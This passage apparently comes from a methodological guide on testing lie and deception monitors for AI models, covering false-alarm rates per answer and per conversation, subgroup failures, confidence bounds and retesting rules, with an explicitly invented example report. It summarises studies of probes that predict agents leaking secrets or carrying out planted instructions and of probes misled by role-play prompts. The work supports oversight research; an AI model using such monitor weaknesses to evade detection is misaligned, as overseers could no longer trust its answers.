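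Careless labelling can hide a shortage of correct answers. Mittal and Mittal also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They marked the answers with a standard automatic method, which counted about 60% as correct, although published accuracy for models of this size is below 30%. If the true figure was no higher than that, roughly half of the "correct" answers were wrong. All four detectors scored close to chance on these labels, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59, compared with 0.69 to 0.89 on the trivia questions.

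### One answer or a whole conversation

An alarm that flags 5% of truthful answers flags a much larger share of truthful conversations, because each answer is another chance of a false alarm. If the chances are independent, a conversation with *n* truthful answers gets at least one flag with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

where *p* is the rate per answer. Without independence, Gao shows that the rate per conversation can lie anywhere between *p* and *np*, capped at 100%.

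| Truthful answers per conversation | At least one flag, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 5% | 50% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 5% | 100% |

For a given false alarm rate per answer, the share of conversations with at least one false alarm is lowest if the alarm flags every answer in a few conversations and none in the rest. It is highest if no conversation gets more than one flag. The tester has to score whole conversations to find where an alarm falls between these extremes, because testing more single answers doesn't show how flags are spread across conversations. If the flags are independent, keeping the share at 5% for conversations with ten answers requires a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per answer.

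Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured both rates for an alarm on AI agents. One agent held a secret, such as a password-like token, and was told never to share it. A second agent spent up to 20 rounds asking for it. Before each model call (one request to the model, which produces a message or an action), a probe read the first agent's activations and predicted whether that call would leak the secret.

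Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where the second agent never asked for the secret. In test episodes where the agent was asked for the secret and always refused, the probe flagged 77 of 1,407 calls, or 5.5%. But those flags were spread over 30 of the 51 episodes, so 59% of the episodes had at least one false alarm. If each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, an episode with the median 23 calls would have a 69% chance of at least one false alarm. The actual share was lower because flags tended to cluster in the same episodes.

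Which rate matters depends on what a flag does. If it sends one call to a reviewer, 5.5% describes the workload. If it stops the agent, most agents that were following their orders would be stopped. Raghav also tried a stricter threshold, chosen to flag about one refusing episode in twenty:

| Threshold set for | Refusing calls flagged | Refusing episodes flagged | Leaking episodes caught by the first leak |
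|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of control calls | 77 of 1,407 (5.5%) | 30 of 51 (59%) | 33 of 38 (87%) |
| About 5% of refusing episodes | 2 of 1,407 (0.1%) | 2 of 51 (4%) | 10 of 38 (26%) |

Raghav chose the stricter threshold using the test episodes, to show the trade-off, so the second row is not a fair test of that threshold. A per-episode threshold set on the probe's training episodes flagged 29% of the test episodes in which the model refused.

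Treating the 1,407 calls as independent would give an exact interval of about 4.3% to 6.8%, which is too narrow because the calls are clustered in only 51 episodes. Counting episodes, which are separate cases, gives a wider interval of 44% to 72%.

A tester can set the false-alarm limit for the larger unit, such as a whole solution, from the start. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tested monitors that score each step of a mathematical solution and flag the whole solution if any step crosses the threshold. Three methods were meant to keep false alarms per solution within a limit with high confidence. Two stayed within the limit throughout, but the third exceeded it on one model when the limit was 5% or 10%.

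Conversations that contain both truths and lies need their own counting rule. Of the 82 cases in Gao's test on planted instructions, 31 included both safe and unsafe attempts. Gao counted these cases towards both error rates, since the monitor could wrongly flag a safe attempt and also catch an unsafe one. If Gao had used only cases with no unsafe attempts, the false-alarm rate would have been based on 44 cases instead of 75.

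The share of conversations flagged also does not show how many flags each one gets. *OptArgus* (2026), which looks for errors in mathematical models written by AI, therefore reports both the share of 484 error-free cases with no findings and the average number of findings per case. If one alarm raises one false flag in each of ten conversations and another raises eight in each, both flag the same share of conversations, but the second gives reviewers eight times as many flags to read.

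### Why one overall rate can hide a bad group

If the overall false-alarm rate is *f* and a group makes up a share *w* of the truths, the group's own rate can be as high as *f*/*w*. An alarm that meets a 5% limit overall could therefore flag half the truths in a group that makes up a tenth of all the truths.

Both false alarms by Gao's text monitor at the stricter threshold came from the Slack tasks. The 14.29% false alarm rate on those tasks implies only 14 Slack cases, so the exact interval for the rate is 1.8% to 42.8%. For the other 61 cases, which had no false alarms, it is 0% to 5.9%. With four groups of tasks, two false alarms placed at random would land in the same group at least a quarter of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that Slack tasks have a higher false alarm rate than the others.

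The worst group in a table often looks bad by chance. Suppose an alarm has a true false-alarm rate of 5% in each of ten groups, and the test has 20 true answers per group. There is a 54% chance that at least one group will show a rate of 15% or more. Testers should choose the groups before scoring and give the count for each one.

Differences between groups can be real even when the counts are small. In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 31 of 160 questions across the four hidden habits, and the two Qwen models on 1 and 4, a gap too large to be due to chance. But each of the false-confession rates mentioned earlier is based on only 40 questions, and the interval for 8 of 40 is 9% to 36%, so the results don't show which habit draws the most false confessions from Llama.

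### Groups to report for a lie alarm

The most obvious way to divide the answers is by topic. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) tested scores computed from a model's internal states. On the most severe errors, the best score for maths had an AUROC of 0.92. A different score worked best for history and counting, with AUROCs of only 0.75 and 0.65.

Long correct answers need a separate false-alarm rate because an alarm may respond to length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones, and that length alone often detected errors as well as more complicated methods. An alarm that relies on length would flag long correct answers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found no consistent link between length and the uncertainty measures it tested, but for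 one model, the share of answers with hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Only 15% of the longest answers were free of hallucinations, so a tester would need many long answers to measure the false-alarm rate.

Cautious wording can also trigger false alarms. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. An alarm that flagged every hedged answer and no others would therefore have a false-alarm rate of 11.1% and miss about three quarters of the errors. More than a third of the hedged answers were correct. In the study of geometric metrics, the internal-state scores also rose somewhat for answers that merely sounded unsure, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.69.

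Some true answers are surprising in their context. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests such answers with a prompt that tells a model to play someone who denies basic facts, such as a believer in a flat Earth. After this prompt, the researchers inserted either the false answer the model had given in that role or the true one it had given as an ordinary assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, a rebuilt did-you-lie probe had an AUROC of 0.90 when each answer followed its original prompt, but 0.33 when both followed the role-play prompt.

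The bound used earlier, AUROC ≥ *c*(1 − *f*), implies that to catch 80% of the false answers in each role, the probe would have to flag at least 59% of the true ones on average. Those true answers are probably rare in use, because the model would seldom give them in that role by itself. The result still shows that the probe partly responds to whether an answer fits the prompt.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a more natural case. The prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and a user asked about software problems in the 737 MAX. A general deception probe flagged the model's truthful answer, but a probe trained on overt lies correctly did not.

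The general probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction, so fiction needs its own row in the results. The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.98 in the role-play test, but even it did worst on characters from fictional worlds.

Other groups show up only when someone reads the false alarms. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), six of one detector's seven false alarms were on answers whose figures were copied correctly from the source but written with a currency sign. The tester should report such a pattern and check it on new data, but keep the answers in the count.

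Reading the false alarms may also reveal faults in the test. After the runs, Nusrat found that the benchmark's rule for one type of radiation shielding differed from the official report it was based on. A calculation labelled correct was wrong under the official rule, and models had flagged it in 6 of 24 checks. Nusrat kept the original grading and described the problem separately, so readers can see the planned result and why part of it is doubtful.

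### More data for a limit in every group

An operator might require the false-alarm rate to stay within 5% in the worst group instead of on average. A group with the minimum of 59 truths then meets the limit, with 95% confidence, only if the alarm flags none of them. A group needs 93 truths to allow one false alarm, 124 to allow two and 234 to allow six.

Suppose an alarm's true rate is 2% in each of five groups, well within the limit. With 59 correct answers per group, a group passes only if it has no false alarms. Each group has only a 30% chance of passing, and the chance that all five pass is about 0.3%. With 234 correct answers per group, or 1,170 in total, the chance of passing rises to about 81% for each group but only 35% for all five. A tester who can't collect that many correct answers can still report results by group, but should set the formal limit on the overall rate.

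### A model report

A report should give the expected precision (the share of alarms that are real) at several base rates, with a range for each. Nusrat's five best checkers wrongly flagged at most 4% of correct calculations. If 1% of calculations were wrong, 20% to 100% of their alarms on final results would be real, depending on the model. But these estimates are very uncertain because they rest on a few false alarms in 150, and their 95% lower bounds were only 10% to 28%.

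The table below shows the results of a test of the invented company's alarm from the specimen criterion. All the figures are invented except the intervals and precisions, which are calculated from the invented counts.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Alarm | Probe version 1.4, layer 20, read after each complete answer |
| Unit | One answer |
| Threshold | 0.64, fixed before the test; flags only higher scores |
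| Source of the threshold | 13th highest score among 1,000 separate truthful answers from ordinary use; at most 2% false alarms with 95% confidence |
| False alarms, ordinary use | 17 of 1,000 truths: 1.7% (1.0% to 2.7%) |
| False alarms, under pressure | 27 of 300 truths: 9.0% (6.0% to 12.8%) |
| Lies caught | 246 of 300: 82.0% (77.2% to 86.2%) |
| Missing scores | 4 of 1,600, counted above as 1 false alarm in ordinary use and 3 missed lies |
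| Truthful conversations of ten answers with at least one flag, from a separate set | 22 of 200: 11.0% (7.0% to 16.2%) |
| Group: medical questions | 1 of 150 truths: 0.7% (0.0% to 3.7%) |
| Group: longest fifth of answers | 5 of 200 truths: 2.5% (0.8% to 5.7%) |
| Group: hedged answers | 6 of 110 truths: 5.5% (2.0% to 11.5%) |
| Group: surprising truths | 3 of 40 truths: 7.5% (1.6% to 20.4%) |
| Group: fiction | 6 of 60 truths: 10.0% (3.8% to 20.5%) |
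| Expected precision if 0.1% of answers are lies | 5% (3% to 8%) |
| If 1% are lies | 33% (22% to 47%) |
| If 5% are lies | 72% (60% to 82%) |

The ranges beside the rates are exact 95% intervals. The lower end of each precision range uses the least favourable ends of the intervals for false alarms in ordinary use and for lies caught, and the upper end uses the most favourable ends. The groups come from the 1,000 ordinary truths. They overlap, since a long answer can also be hedged, so their false alarms add up to more than the total of 17.

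## Deciding whether the alarm passed, failed or was not tested enough

The invented company's alarm caught 246 of 300 lies (82.0%) and flagged 17 of 1,000 truthful answers from ordinary use (1.7%). It fails the specimen criterion even though both rates meet the limits of at least 80% and at most 3%, because the 95% confidence bound for each rate must also meet its limit. The upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 2.5%, which is low enough, but the lower bound on the catch rate is about 78%, which is too low. An alarm with a true catch rate of 79% would catch at least 246 of 300 lies in about one test in nine.

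### Measured rate or confidence bound

A criterion can apply its limit to the measured rate or to the confidence bound. With 200 truthful answers and a 5% limit, a rule based on the measured rate allows 10 false alarms. A rule based on the bound allows fewer, because the count has to be so low that it would be unlikely if the true rate were 5%. At one-sided 95% confidence, the most it allows is the largest *k* for which

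Σ C(*n*, *i*) *L*^*i* (1 − *L*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *k*, is at most 0.05,

where *n* is the number of truthful answers and *L* is the limit. For 200 answers the sum is 2.6% when *k* is 4 and 6.2% when *k* is 5, so the alarm passes with at most 4 false alarms. For 1,000 answers it passes with at most 38.

The next table gives the chance of passing under each rule.

| True false-alarm rate | 200 truths, measured rate (at most 10) | 200 truths, bound (at most 4) | 1,000 truths, measured rate (at most 50) | 1,000 truths, bound (at most 38) |
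|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.7% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 96% | 28% | over 99.9% | 94% |
| 5% | 58% | 3% | 54% | 4% |
| 7% | 17% | 0.1% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

Under the measured-rate rule, an alarm slightly over the limit passes almost half the time, however large the test. Under the bound rule, such an alarm nearly always fails, but good alarms can also fail if the test is small. For example, an alarm whose true rate is 3% fails the bound rule 72% of the time when tested on 200 truths, but passes 94% of the time when tested on 1,000.

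The choice between the measured rate and the bound depends on which mistake would do more harm. The measured rate may be good enough if an alarm with a 6% false-alarm rate is nearly as useful as one with 5%, but the bound is the better basis if the operator will tell others that the limit holds. Gao compares measured rates with the limits, but sets the threshold by a rule that already leaves a margin for false alarms, though not for the catch rate.

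### Choosing the number of answers beforehand

For the catch rate, the bound rule requires the alarm to catch so many of the tested lies that the result would be unlikely if it really caught only 80% of lies.

| Lies in the test | Number the alarm must catch | Chance of passing if it really catches 85% | If it really catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 35% | 88% |
| 300 | 252 | 72% | over 99% |
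| 400 | 334 | 82% | over 99% |

To choose the size of the test, the tester first estimates the alarm's true rate from earlier data. The tester then works out the passing count for a given number of answers and calculates the chance that an alarm with that true rate would reach it. If the chance is too low, the test needs more answers. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives this calculation for systems that answer only some of the questions they receive, and warns that the sample needed can grow rapidly as the true rate approaches the limit.

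*KinyaMed* (2026) shows that the number of test cases needed rises quickly as a system's true detection rate gets closer to the pass mark. It requires a system to recognise at least 91% of critical cases, with the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval above that mark, and aims for at least an 80% chance of passing. That takes 145 cases if the true rate is 97%, 365 if it is 95% and 1,535 if it is 93%. A test based on an overly optimistic guess about a lie alarm's detection rate would therefore be much too small.

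An alarm's chance of passing can fall as the test gets larger. With a 5% limit, the rule allows no false alarms at either 59 or 92 truths. An alarm that wrongly flags 1% of truths in the long run has a 55% chance of passing with 59 truths but only 40% with 92, because each extra answer is another chance for a disqualifying false alarm. At 93 truths the rule allows one false alarm, and the chance of passing jumps to 76%. *KinyaMed* guards against picking a lucky size by requiring the 80% chance of passing to hold for the next nine sizes as well.

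An alarm has to meet both limits, which makes passing harder. If it has a 92% chance of meeting the false-alarm limit and a 72% chance of meeting the catch-rate limit, and the two results are independent, it has a 66% chance of passing. The tester doesn't need stricter confidence levels to allow for the two comparisons. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* explains, for medical tests, that a claim of success requires rejecting both possible shortcomings. An alarm that really exceeds the false-alarm limit will appear to meet it at most 5% of the time, so it can't pass more often than that.

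A very good result on one measure can't make up for a failure on the other. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* states this rule for its 27 criteria.

### When the verdict is "not tested enough"

A good alarm can still miss the bound. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) studies how many automated checks a machine-learning model should have to pass before release. He writes that if none of the proposed rules can be certified, the cause may be too little data, rules that really fall short, or cautious bounds, and the data may not show which.

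The company's 246 catches, for example, are compatible with a true catch rate on either side of 80%. The alarm needed at least 252 to pass, and only 227 or fewer would have been strong evidence that the true rate was below 80%.

It is safer to label a result in that range "not tested enough" only if the test had fewer lies or truths than minimums written down beforehand. If every such result got that label, a disappointing alarm would rarely fail, and its developer could always ask for another try. The specimen criterion requires at least 250 lies, and the company's test had 300, so its alarm failed.

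Gao used this verdict in both of the tests planned in advance. In the test on planted instructions, the agent carried out the instructions in 38 cases, fewer than the required 40, so Gao labelled the result "support-insufficient".

The main activation monitor would not have passed even if it had caught both missing cases. At the looser threshold, it caught 20 of the 38, with an exact 95% interval of 36% to 69%. Two more catches would have made the rate 22 of 40, or 55%, still far below the required 80%. A test that is too small to meet its own rules can still give strong evidence against an alarm, so the tester should report the counts along with the verdict.

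The test on web-agent failures stopped earlier because it had only 23 calibration cases, and setting a threshold for even a 10% limit required 29. Gao did not count the resulting zero false alarms as a success, and the zero catch rate doesn't show that the monitor failed. The test data also included only 28 cases without a failure, one fewer than Gao had required.

Sometimes only part of a test has too few examples. One check in *SafeRestore* (2026), a paper on repairing industrial images, needed at least 19 clean images even if no errors occurred, but had only 10 to 13. The paper reports its results on those images but does not certify that part. A lie-alarm test could likewise report results for a small group, such as answers about medicine, without certifying the alarm for that group.

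Most existing test sets are too small to test very strict limits. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. If a model gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, a set of 313 prompts would miss the problem 73% of the time. Cutting that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, which matches the minimum given earlier for a 0.1% limit on false alarms. The largest of the eight sets has 2,100.

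The operator usually makes the same immediate decision whether the alarm failed or the test was too small, since neither result justifies using the alarm. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a method for checking the behaviour of AI agents, therefore uses only "met" and "unmet", but adds a marker when "unmet" means that there was too little evidence. The operator can then see whether to collect more data or, if the alarm clearly failed, to improve it.

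### Gao's ladder of claims

An alarm that doesn't pass may still have shown something useful, and the three levels of claim Gao uses, described earlier, record how much. At the lowest level, the signal is readable. At the second, it adds to what the text shows, meaning the confidence interval for its gain over a text-only alarm lies above zero. At the third, it works as an alarm, which also requires a minimum number of test cases set in advance.

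Beating the text-only alarm shows only that a probe got more help from the activations than that particular alarm got from the text. The activations need not contain any information missing from the text, because the model computes them from the text it reads. An ideal reader with access to all the same text could therefore do at least as well as any probe.

A program assigns the level from the frozen results. It can't retrain a monitor, look for a better threshold or drop cases. Gao checked the program on 20 artificial examples of invalid claims and other difficult situations. None of the four settings reached the third level.

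| What the monitor predicts | Gain from adding activations (95% interval) | Highest claim supported | What stopped it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 26 points more caught at the 5% budget (15 to 43) | Adds to what the text shows | No minimum test size set in advance |
| Refusals | 11 points more caught at the 5% budget (8 to 14) | Adds to what the text shows | No minimum test size set in advance |
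| Planted instructions carried out | 3 points fewer caught at the 5% budget (8 fewer to 0) | Readable | No gain, too few positive cases, and a threshold that did not carry over |
| Web-agent failures | AUROC 0.02 higher (0.01 lower to 0.06 higher) | Readable | No clear gain, and too few calibration and test cases |

The monitors in the first two rows also missed the required catch rate of 80%, so they would have stopped at the same level even with a minimum test size.

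The levels can't be used to rank the four monitors, because the text-only alarms they were compared with differed in strength. For high-stakes inputs, the text-only alarm used simple word features. For planted instructions, it also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model, twice the size of the model whose activations the probe used. Activations might have shown a gain there too if the text-only alarm had been weaker.

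Based on the training data, activations already seemed unlikely to add anything for planted instructions. Gao ran the test anyway, without changing the layer or the method, and reported the negative result. A developer could have switched to a more promising layer at that stage without breaking the rules, because the test set was still sealed, but would have had to record the change.

### The compliance-detector audit

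The near miss mentioned earlier, in which a detector met the criterion in 11 subject areas but needed 12, comes from an August 2026 audit, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* Compliance detectors check whether a text describes a breach of a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The researchers built one from a model's activations using ten labelled pairs of examples. Before running any experiments, they required it to beat the best of several trivial baselines in at least 12 of 20 areas, with each win statistically significant after correcting for the 20 comparisons.

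An earlier calculation had given 13 wins, but it contained two errors. First, a filter on file names had silently dropped the baseline that scored texts by a measure of positive or negative sentiment learned from film reviews. This baseline was the strongest in 14 of the 20 areas. Second, a rounding error added a win in one area. The corrected significance level there was 0.03 × 20/12, which is exactly 0.05 and should not have counted as a win, but the computer stored it as 0.0499… and counted it as one.

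With both errors fixed, the detector had 11 wins and failed. Its average AUROC was 0.952, against 0.925 for the best baseline in each area. The researchers had put the sentiment baseline on their list before the experiments, so restoring it did not change the criterion.

A researcher could easily have turned this failure into a pass by dropping the areas with few test cases, arguing quite reasonably that they were too small for a fair test. Five of the 20 areas had fewer than 100 test cases, one of them only 16, and the detector won in none of these. It won in 11 of the other 15, or 73%, well above the 60% implied by the pass mark of 12 out of 20.

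The argument has some merit, but only the results prompted it. It should have been made before the experiments, by setting a minimum number of cases per area. Having too few cases also doesn't explain every failure, since the detector failed on data-protection law and fundamental rights with 100 cases each, and the baselines there were not exceptionally strong.

The researchers call the result a limit on the detector's absolute performance and say that their practical claims do not depend on it. That defence has to be judged separately for each claim.

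- The main finding of the audit is that detectors mostly ignore the rule they are supposed to apply. Deleting the rule from the text changed the average AUROC from 0.952 to 0.955, with no significant fall in any area. This finding survives, because it doesn't require the detector to be any good.
- The detector also helped choose between several responses to the same instruction, raising the share that followed it by 5.2 percentage points over random choice. A separate program checked the responses, so this result has its own evidence and also survives.
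- The claim that the detector outperforms commercial-style safety filters survives in form but means less. Simple word counts reached an AUROC of 0.896 on the same task, which also beat most of the filters. Much of the advantage probably came from having training examples of the right kind.
- The claim that the detector reliably beats trivial methods does not survive.

A claim first made after the failure would need a new test to count as more than a suggestion. The researchers also withdrew an earlier draft's column of similar counts for other models, because those counts used an incomplete set of baselines and did not follow the registered criterion.

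### Corrections and amendments

The tester should fix code that applied the criterion incorrectly, even after the test. This is a correction, whereas changing what the criterion requires is an amendment. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart, so the tester should publish both the original and the corrected result and explain why they differ.

Corrections can introduce bias even when each one is right, because a developer will look hard for mistakes after an alarm fails but may not look at all after it passes. The compliance researchers' corrections are more believable because they turned a pass into a failure. When a correction turns a failure into a pass, someone outside the team should repeat the calculation. Better still, the team can test the scoring code on invented data before the real test, when nobody knows whether fixing an error would help the alarm pass.

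Changing the criteria before scoring does little harm if the tester logs the change. Suppose the company finds that only 240 lies remain in its test set after labelling. It can collect more, or lower the minimum and record why, as long as nobody has seen a score. Once someone has seen the scores, the original verdict has to stand, and a changed limit applies only to the next test.

The earlier distinction between a faulty run and a failed criterion mattered in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*. One of its two stages failed a check that the researchers had requested each sample only once, although all 320 samples were valid. The researchers reported the fault and still counted the stage as unsupported, because it had also failed its scientific criteria.

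### Trying again

A revised alarm needs a new sealed test set because its developers have learned from the old one. Even if they never look at individual answers, they know the overall result and will keep the changes that improve it. The effect can be large. Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired checks accepted none of the old damaged examples but 23.3% of the new ones.

Keeping the old test and adding answers until the alarm passes isn't a safe alternative. Pollanen warns that rechecking an ordinary confidence bound as data arrive gives no valid guarantee, and *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) measured the effect in a simulation. The true error rate was equal to the 2% limit, so every pass was a mistake. A single check after 20,000 samples gave a false pass 4.4% of the time. Recalculating the same bound after every five samples and stopping at the first pass gave one 33% of the time.

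In that simulation, two statistical methods designed for repeated checks gave false passes 3.3% and 0.05% of the time. A tester who expects lies to arrive slowly could use one of them, but has to choose it before the test begins.

Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely, even on new test sets, just as trying several versions does. An alarm with a true false-alarm rate of 5% has a 2.6% chance of passing one test of 200 truths with a 5% limit, but a nearly one in four chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. Every report should therefore give the number of earlier attempts.

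A tester can also plan for several attempts by dividing the 5% chance of a false pass between them. With two attempts, each gets 2.5%, and the maximum number of false alarms allowed among 1,000 truths falls from 38 to 36. Pollanen uses the same approach to compare a fixed shortlist of options on one set of data. With five versions of an alarm, each would get 1%, and the maximum would be 34. This works only if the developer fixes all five versions before seeing any test results.

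The invented company has little reason to retest its alarm without changing it. If the true catch rate is the 82% it measured, the alarm would pass a new test with 300 lies only about one time in five. The test would need around 2,400 lies to give the alarm an 80% chance of passing. Raising the true catch rate to 86% or 87% would probably be less work than collecting that many, and the company can use the 300 lies from the failed test as training data.
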